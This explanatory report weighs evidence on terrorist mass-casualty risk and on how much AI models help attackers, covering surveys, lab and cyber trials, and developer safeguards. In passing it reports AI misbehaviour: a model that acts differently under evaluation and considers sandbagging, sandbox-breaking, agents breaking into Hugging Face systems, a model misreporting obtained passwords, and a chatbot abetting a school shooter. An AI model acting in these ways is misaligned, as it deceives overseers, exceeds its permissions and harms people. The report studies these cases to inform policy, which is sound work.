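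Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the group's failure as a sign that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is much harder than many had claimed. On this view, if a rich and dedicated group could not do it, few others could. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a similar argument, and adds that exercises predicting catastrophe have often used unrealistic assumptions about disease. Aum's leader, Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

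Bleek found "grounds for both comfort and concern". He thought the cult failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent. Failure did not discourage the cult, and it had years to try again. After neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground.

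These two readings are compatible, but the case supports one more strongly than the other. It proves that a wealthy group can want to kill on a huge scale and keep trying for years. But a single failure is weak evidence about the chance of success, because even if half of such programmes succeeded, the first would have a 50% chance of failing. The details of the failure are better evidence. The cult probably never had an agent that could hurt anyone, and Bleek thinks that if it had, it would probably have failed at a later stage. This suggests a group as careless as Aum would usually fail, but it doesn't show how a careful one would do.

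### Nuclear terrorism and the multiplication of guesses

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so estimates of how likely such an attack is rest almost entirely on judgement. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites estimates of the yearly probability that range from one in three billion to more than one in two.

Part of this gap exists because the two figures measure different things. The higher figure comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that an attack was more likely than not in the following decade. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year. The lower figure, from John Mueller, is the chance that one group's attempt would succeed. He listed about twenty obstacles and gave the group a one-in-three chance of overcoming each, which makes the chance of overcoming all twenty about one in 3.5 billion.

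The group's chance of overcoming all twenty obstacles depends heavily on its chance of overcoming each one. If the chance at each step is 50%, the overall chance is about one in a million, and if it is 90%, the overall chance is 12%.

Multiplying in this way also assumes that a group which has overcome ten obstacles is no more likely than any other to overcome the eleventh. Suppose 99 groups in 100 have a one-in-three chance at each step, and the hundredth is more capable and has a nine-in-ten chance. The average chance at the first step is still only about 34%. But the chance that a group picked at random gets through all twenty steps is about one in 820, over four million times higher than if every group had a one-in-three chance at each step. Nearly all of that chance comes from the capable group. An accurate estimate for a typical terrorist group can therefore greatly understate the overall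 danger.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, estimated in 2006 that the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world within a decade was 29%, or about 3.4% a year. One step in his estimate was buying nuclear material on the black market, which he gave a 20% chance of success. Downes and Hobbs point out that he had evidence from only two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and that neither had succeeded. Bunn acknowledged this limitation.

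Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little relevant information to give it a meaningful probability. They compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. This goes too far, because analysts know a good deal about where nuclear material is, how well guards protect it and how thieves have stolen it. But their advice on using the models is sound, because if Allison and Mueller each gave a figure for every step, readers could see which steps they disagreed about, and researchers could look for evidence on those.

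### Expert forecasts of biological attacks

Experts disagree almost as widely about biological weapons. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued that judging the security risks of biological research requires first knowing how likely a biological attack is. They surveyed specialists about the chance of a large attack within ten years, and the answers ranged from very unlikely to practically certain.

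Some high answers in such surveys may come from people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. In 2005, the office of US senator Richard Lugar surveyed experts about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) includes tests indicating that unusually many of the survey's answers fell between 50% and 59%.

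In 2025, researchers asked narrower questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records as general forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then asked how the answer would change under various conditions. The median answers from the experts were:

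| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' parameters private and make the models harder to misuse, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders.

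Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from Google and Anthropic now also outperform experts on the test. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply that the median should then have risen to 1.5%.

After AI had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a very similar question to 77 experts and forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered a second time, after learning that AI gave novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. Different people answered the 2025 survey, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The earlier experts probably expected a higher risk because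 they took the test as a sign of practical ability, and it turned out to be a poor one. The 1.5% is therefore not a sound estimate of the present risk.

AI passed the written test years earlier than forecasters expected but helped novices in the laboratory less than expected. The forecasters' figures for epidemics include laboratory accidents, so the chance of a deliberate attack must be lower than those figures.

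Respondents disagreed widely around the median. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. This matters for the expected loss. If four experts say 0.005%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 4%, the median is 0.3%, but the average is about 1.15%, mostly because of the 4% estimate. An official who uses the median in effect ignores how high that estimate is.

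Respondents agreed more closely after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Some of them may have deferred to the group, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had reached it independently.

Specialists also tend to be more worried than generalists. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which biorisk experts put the probability of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years at more than twice the general forecasters' estimate. The experts may know more, or people who fear pandemics may be more likely to study them. The general forecasters came closer to the result of the laboratory trial, which counts slightly in their favour.

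Another approach is to calculate the risk from its parts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. These estimates are close to the experts' forecasts, but the two results are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for this paper.

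### What years without an attack show

It is tempting to settle the matter by pointing out that none of these catastrophes has happened. Suppose that the yearly chance of an attack is *p*, that it never changes, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of *n* years without an attack is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this 5%:

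(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the roughly eighty years since the first nuclear explosions, so the yearly chance could have been as high as about 3.75%.

This is enough to reject a yearly chance of one in two, which would almost certainly have produced an attack within five years, but not Bunn's estimate of 3.4%. If Bunn was right, there was a 50% chance of no attack in the two decades since he published his estimate. Allison's forecast is even harder to test, because it applied only if governments carried on as they were, and they went on to spend billions of dollars on nuclear security.

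The 3.75% is an upper limit, and the record does little to distinguish between risks well below it. The chance of eighty years without such an event is 45% if the yearly risk is 1% and 99.9% if it is 0.001%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should now think the lower one a little over twice as likely as the higher, although they differ a thousandfold. Ruling out the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic would take about a thousand years without one.

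The calculation also depends on *p* staying the same. If a new technology makes attacks easier, the years before it arrived are little guide to the risk afterward. AI has matched the virologists on their test for about a year and a half. If that had changed the danger completely, the period since then would rule out only a yearly chance above 86%.

Precautions make the record harder still to interpret, because it reflects the risk with them in place, while break-even analysis needs the chance of an attack without them. If nuclear security has removed 90% of the risk, eighty years with no attack are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 37.5% without that security. But a supporter of any useless precaution could make the same argument, so it needs separate evidence that the precaution works, such as thefts that guards prevented.

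### Which estimates would change a decision

Officials do not always need to resolve these disagreements. If a measure would halve the risk of an epidemic causing $1 trillion in damage, for example, what they need to know depends on the measure's cost.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 2% |

More than half of the forecasters would support the cheapest measure, and at least half would reject the most expensive one. When the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, the $1 billion measure went from clearly worth buying to just breaking even. Better estimates are most useful in cases like this, where they can affect the decision.

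The estimated effect of a precaution can matter as much as the size of the threat. If AI helps half of non-experts make a virus, experts' median forecasts imply that safeguards would lower the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, that would save an average of 850 lives a year. At $7 million per life, the safeguards would be worth up to about $6 billion a year. If they worked only a tenth as well against the same threat, they would be worth up to about $600 million a year.

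Repeating the laboratory trial with newer AI models would help, though perhaps less than hoped. Forecasters said that if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the chance of a large epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That rise is small compared with the two-hundredfold gap between the estimates of the most and least worried quarters of the group. Much of their disagreement must be about something else, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and would persist after failing.

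Less effort has gone into finding that out. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* argues that many assessments concentrate on narrow technical details and neglect the social factors that affect what terrorists do. It also found that intelligence analysts had only limited contact with scientific advisers.

Japanese investigators of Aum Shinrikyo concentrated on its chemical weapons because those had killed people. Apparently nobody questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme until researchers interviewed them for Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). By then some had been on death row for years. Governments could question the people behind failed plots much sooner and record why they chose a weapon, where they got stuck and what made them give up or carry on.

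## How much AI adds to what an attacker can do

Knowing where plotters got stuck would help in judging the danger from AI, because a chatbot can remove some obstacles but not others. It is unclear, for example, how many of Aum Shinrikyo's problems better advice would have solved.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. Its size depends on what other resources the attacker has. A novice without a chatbot still has search engines, textbooks and videos, and a government can hire specialists. Almost anyone can also use an older AI model. Marginal risk is the danger that a particular model adds beyond what these resources already make possible.

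The AI developer Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people could already download, to see which gave a novice more help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial was small, covered a single virus and gave no statistically significant result.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% of its previous value. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but by the tenth model the attacker's chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

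An attacker also needs intent, knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and a means of delivery, and AI may help with some of these more than others. Suppose a novice already has the intent, and has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge, 10% the skill, 20% the materials and 50% a means of delivery. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of success. An AI system that told him everything he needed to know would raise this to 1%. More knowledge could not raise it further, because he would still need the skill, the materials and a means of delivery.

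A trained biologist might have the same 50% chance of knowing enough, but an 80% chance of having the skill and a 50% chance each of managing the materials and the delivery. Her overall chance of success would be 10%, and perfect knowledge would raise it to 20%. AI that supplied that knowledge would double the chance for both of them, but it would add 10 percentage points to hers and only half a point to his.

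The total danger also depends on how many people attempt an attack. If a helpful chatbot persuaded twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would double even if the chatbot taught them nothing.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do hands-on biology work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave half of them access to the leading AI models of the time, without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. The other half had the internet but no AI.

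The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They used a harmless virus for tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
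| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The top row is weak evidence about AI's effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Active Site, which ran the trial, explained in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

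The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance or more than doubled it.

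The estimate the researchers devised after seeing disappointing data is the better guide here, even though such estimates usually deserve suspicion. The measure they registered in advance could hardly have detected anything smaller than a very large effect.

The trial covered only knowledge and skill. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or build a workspace in secret, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end.

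### Why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3, which had already passed the virology test that the forecasters were asked about. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in a post by one of the trial's co-authors that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. Scores have since risen, and in June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the same test, on which experts averaged 0.22.

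AI also helps novices more with biology problems they can solve at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy rates as about 17% with AI and 5% with only the internet, so the novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong.

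A common explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practising or watching someone else. The trial gives this some support, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Later evidence suggests that bad advice was also to blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right pieces. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most of the 56 lacked manual skill.

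But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed it. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may have been more able in general.

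Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The same trial might therefore show more uplift today, but as of November 2026 nobody had published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection said its own trials were at an early stage.

Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects up to a certain point and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed. A user who knows enough to give such hints will get more out of the same model than a novice will.

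### What AI adds for trained people

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on chemistry, the model similarly gave more useful help to users with more expertise.

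Anthropic has said it will apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches either of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 had reached this threshold and decided to treat the model as if it had. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

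Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially increase the team's chances of developing a new weapon.

Both conclusions can be true because a model can help a specialist without being able to replace one. In the earlier example, AI doubled the trained biologist's chance of success but didn't replace anyone. So a model below the threshold may still add a great deal to the danger from a government or a rich group that employs good scientists.

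The laboratory trial is also consistent with Anthropic's judgement, because it measured how well novices could do physical laboratory work with models from mid-2025, whereas Anthropic mostly measured how well trained people could write plans with a much newer model.

Anthropic's most striking evidence for the model's ability came from an exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. With only six teams, this would happen by luck one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The exercise is therefore some evidence that specialists no longer have a large advantage, but it doesn't show that generalists do better.

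In another exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of their plans, but every plan had critical gaps. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not tell whether any of them would have worked. The company was also evaluating its own product, which it had a commercial interest in releasing.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In its exercises with that model and earlier ones, no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The two judgements may not be directly comparable, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated version of the higher threshold.

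In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). It is unclear from this wording whether any of them wanted a weapon, since research on vaccines and treatments can involve much of the same work.

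### Attacks on computer networks

In a cyberattack, software can supply the knowledge and also carry out most of the hands-on work and the delivery. A chatbot can't do the physical lab work that a biological attack requires, so high test scores are more likely to mean real ability in cyberattacks than in biological ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model averaged 16.

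A later version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. The difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance, but the later version also completed a second simulation that the first version had never finished.

AISI says its simulations are easier to attack than many real targets, because nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. This is only partly reassuring, because many real organisations have weak defences.

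People using AI have done less well than AI on its own, though the models they used were older. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. AI raised the share who completed the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills, but most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

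In the trial, a novice had to understand the model's advice and act on it, whereas in AISI's simulation the model acted by itself, so the user's lack of skill mattered much less. As models do more of the work, trials in which a person types the commands will underestimate what a novice can achieve.

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. If labour was the limit on the group's attacks, the same staff could run five to ten times as many.

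Some outside security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others check it, and the attackers had mostly used familiar hacking tools, so the AI may have added speed more than new ability. Anthropic also said that Claude had sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Even if the company's account is accurate, the AI increased the scale of the attacks rather than giving the attackers new skills, since a state can already hire hackers.

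The same abilities help defenders. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test by Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws, and each round of searching and fixing left fewer flaws to find. How much risk AI adds to a piece of software therefore depends on whether its owner searches for flaws before attackers do.

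### Violent attackers who used chatbots

At least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America have involved generative AI since the beginning of 2025, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), an analysis by ICCT, a research institute in The Hague. In an early case, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion.

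The school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is one of the best documented cases. In February 2026, a teenager killed eight people there and then herself. A reporter obtained her chat history for Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). Over eight months, she had repeatedly talked to ChatGPT about building and using firearms. It answered technical questions about a homemade part, praised it and offered to help fix a fault. It also took part in her fantasies about mass shootings, and in one estimated how many people an attacker might hit.

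A hobbyist forum could probably have answered her technical questions, so the AI may have added little to her knowledge. Its effect on her intent is harder to judge. A forum member might have become suspicious, and eight months of friendly replies from the AI may have made the plan seem more normal. But we can't tell from one case whether she would have given up without those replies.

A public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport, England, heard of more than 30 cases in which AI had assisted mass-casualty attacks, with over 70 deaths, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. That article comes from a news aggregator and gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its figures may also be wrong. The total also covers all deaths in attacks where the attacker used AI, including any that would have happened without it.

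Chatbots are now so common that many attackers would have used one even if it didn't help them. If a third of the adults in a country use chatbots, we should expect about a third of its attackers to use them too. An OpenAI official told the inquiry that the number of cases was unsurprising given how widely people use ChatGPT.

ICCT also cites interviews in which militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, told Cambridge researchers that they used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics. This is better evidence that AI helps attackers than a search history, because the militants described what they found useful. But they may have exaggerated, and the group was killing large numbers of people long before it had chatbots.

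The attackers in these cases used guns, knives, vehicles and explosives. No case involved a biological weapon or another means of killing thousands. AI seems to have made familiar kinds of attack somewhat easier, which may lead to more deaths, but we can infer little from these cases about how much it would help with an unfamiliar kind.

*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. According to the Russian news site The Insider, the chatbots' safeguards stopped the investigators at first. The companies replied that the tests, carried out in the spring, had used older versions. The tests show that determined users could get round the safeguards, but they don't measure how much the chatbots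 added to what the investigators could already do, because nobody checked how good a plan the same investigators could have made with a search engine.

### Why a null result ages quickly

A finding that AI made no significant difference applies only to the models that the researchers tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises an early trial by RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Access to AI made no significant difference to how workable their plans were, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. By 2026, the expert graders in Anthropic's rice exercise estimated that two-person teams had done in 16 hours what would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

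Careful trials are slow compared with the development of new models. Four new leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, according to METR, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The upper limit of 2.62 on the estimated uplift was therefore already out of date for the best available models when it was published.

Tests without real attackers can also overestimate or underestimate uplift, even for the models they cover. The volunteers in the laboratory trial could not study outside their sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A committed attacker could spend years learning to use AI well and combine it with other tools, so the trial may underestimate uplift. But the volunteers also had free equipment, no safety classifiers to get past and no reason to fear the police. A real attacker without those advantages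 might fail long before the AI's advice made any difference.

The models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic also noticed that, on a small fraction of biology tasks, a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards tended to consider refusing or underperforming, but thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

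### A study that could settle more of the question

A better laboratory trial would use current models and more people. If 6% of novices succeed without AI and 12% with it, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues' trial had 76 or 77 in each group. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per person, so a trial with 700 people would cost less than $9 million even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants. METR says most of the costs are fixed and skilled staff are harder to find than money.

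Trials would be cheaper if they recruited people with some training. If biology students succeeded 30% of the time without AI and 60% with it, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The results would probably also be more relevant, because students are closer to the people who could plausibly carry out an attack. METR recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now, because those trials will be harder to design and recruit for.

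The participants could be divided at random into four groups:

- the internet only
- the best open-weight model that is already available
- a new model with its safeguards
- the same new model without its safeguards

The first two groups would show how much attackers can already do, and comparing the fourth with the second would show the new model's marginal risk. Comparing the last two would show how much of the uplift the safeguards remove. Analysts need that figure for break-even analysis and now have to guess it. Participants should have months to practise with the models and should carry out one harmless project from beginning to end.

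METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, which would show whether uplift is growing. This schedule suits models that a company can restrict if a trial reveals a danger, but it works badly for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could be a suitable place for the work. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Since some of the money would come from companies whose models are being tested, the researchers should register their measures in advance and be free to publish whatever they find.

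Laboratory trials cannot measure intent, because the volunteers do what the researchers ask. To study intent, investigators would have to compare chat records and interviews from people who carried out attacks with the same material from people who planned attacks but gave up. If chatbots mostly supply encouragement, the two groups' conversations should differ more in tone than in technical content.

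## When AI developers and governments should act without proof

New AI models appear faster than anyone can run a laboratory trial, so developers have to choose safeguards before they have good evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards several times because they could not rule out that a model was dangerous.

### From a test result to a safeguard

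A capability threshold commits a developer to a particular response if a model turns out to have a particular ability.

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards that it would call for.
2. It tests each new model. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, or specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model.
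3. It compares the results with the threshold. The model may be clearly below it, clearly above it, or too close to tell.
4. If the model is clearly below, the developer keeps its ordinary safeguards. In the other two cases it adds the stronger ones.
5. It goes on testing, and may remove the stronger safeguards if the model proves to be below the threshold after all.

The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a model can do without additional safeguards. If developers added safeguards only when a model was clearly above the threshold, somebody would have to prove the danger first. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company adopted this standard in October 2024, when it began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold.

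OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" has no lower limit, which was also the trouble with Cheney's one percent doctrine. The break-even formula can provide a limit. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $100 million a year and would halve an expected loss of $2 billion a year if the model is above the threshold, but achieve nothing if it is below. They are worth their cost when the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their decisions without giving a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 50% chance or a 2% chance.

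### Two precautions against biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed these protections but could not rule it out. The threshold for needing them was close to the lower of the two that Anthropic later applied to Mythos 5 (significant help for people with basic technical training), but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not approach the threshold, so at that time it could still use tests to distinguish between the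 two models.

The main precaution was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters. One of these controls limits how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Because the parameters are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

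Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use. It also said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. These are good reasons for acting early with a reversible measure, and they resemble the case for vaccinating health workers against smallpox in stages.

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on websites and in other software. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so. According to Fortune (2025), the precautions included making the system refuse requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review.

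In both cases the developer bore the burden of proof, but it also decided whether it had met that burden. A critic's post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI's standard for protecting its models from theft was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same High rating in biology, again without definitive evidence, and was still treating its recent models that way in February 2026. The tests have also become less useful. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high (Anthropic, 2026). A developer in this position cannot meet the burden of proof even if its model is harmless, much as Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed. The rule then puts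 the same safeguards on every new model and no longer helps identify the more dangerous ones.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's cyber ratings followed a similar course at first. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for writing software, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. In February 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was High, so it treated the model as if it were. Fortune (2026) lists the precautions, which included automated monitoring and keeping advanced abilities for trusted users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the model "hits 'high'", although his company had said it had no definitive evidence of this. His wording shows how easily people can mistake a precaution for a finding when they repeat it.

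OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is much more demanding. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools.

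OpenAI had another reason to be careful inside the company after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. It also said that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

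By 1 September, OpenAI had positive evidence of the danger. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system. Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

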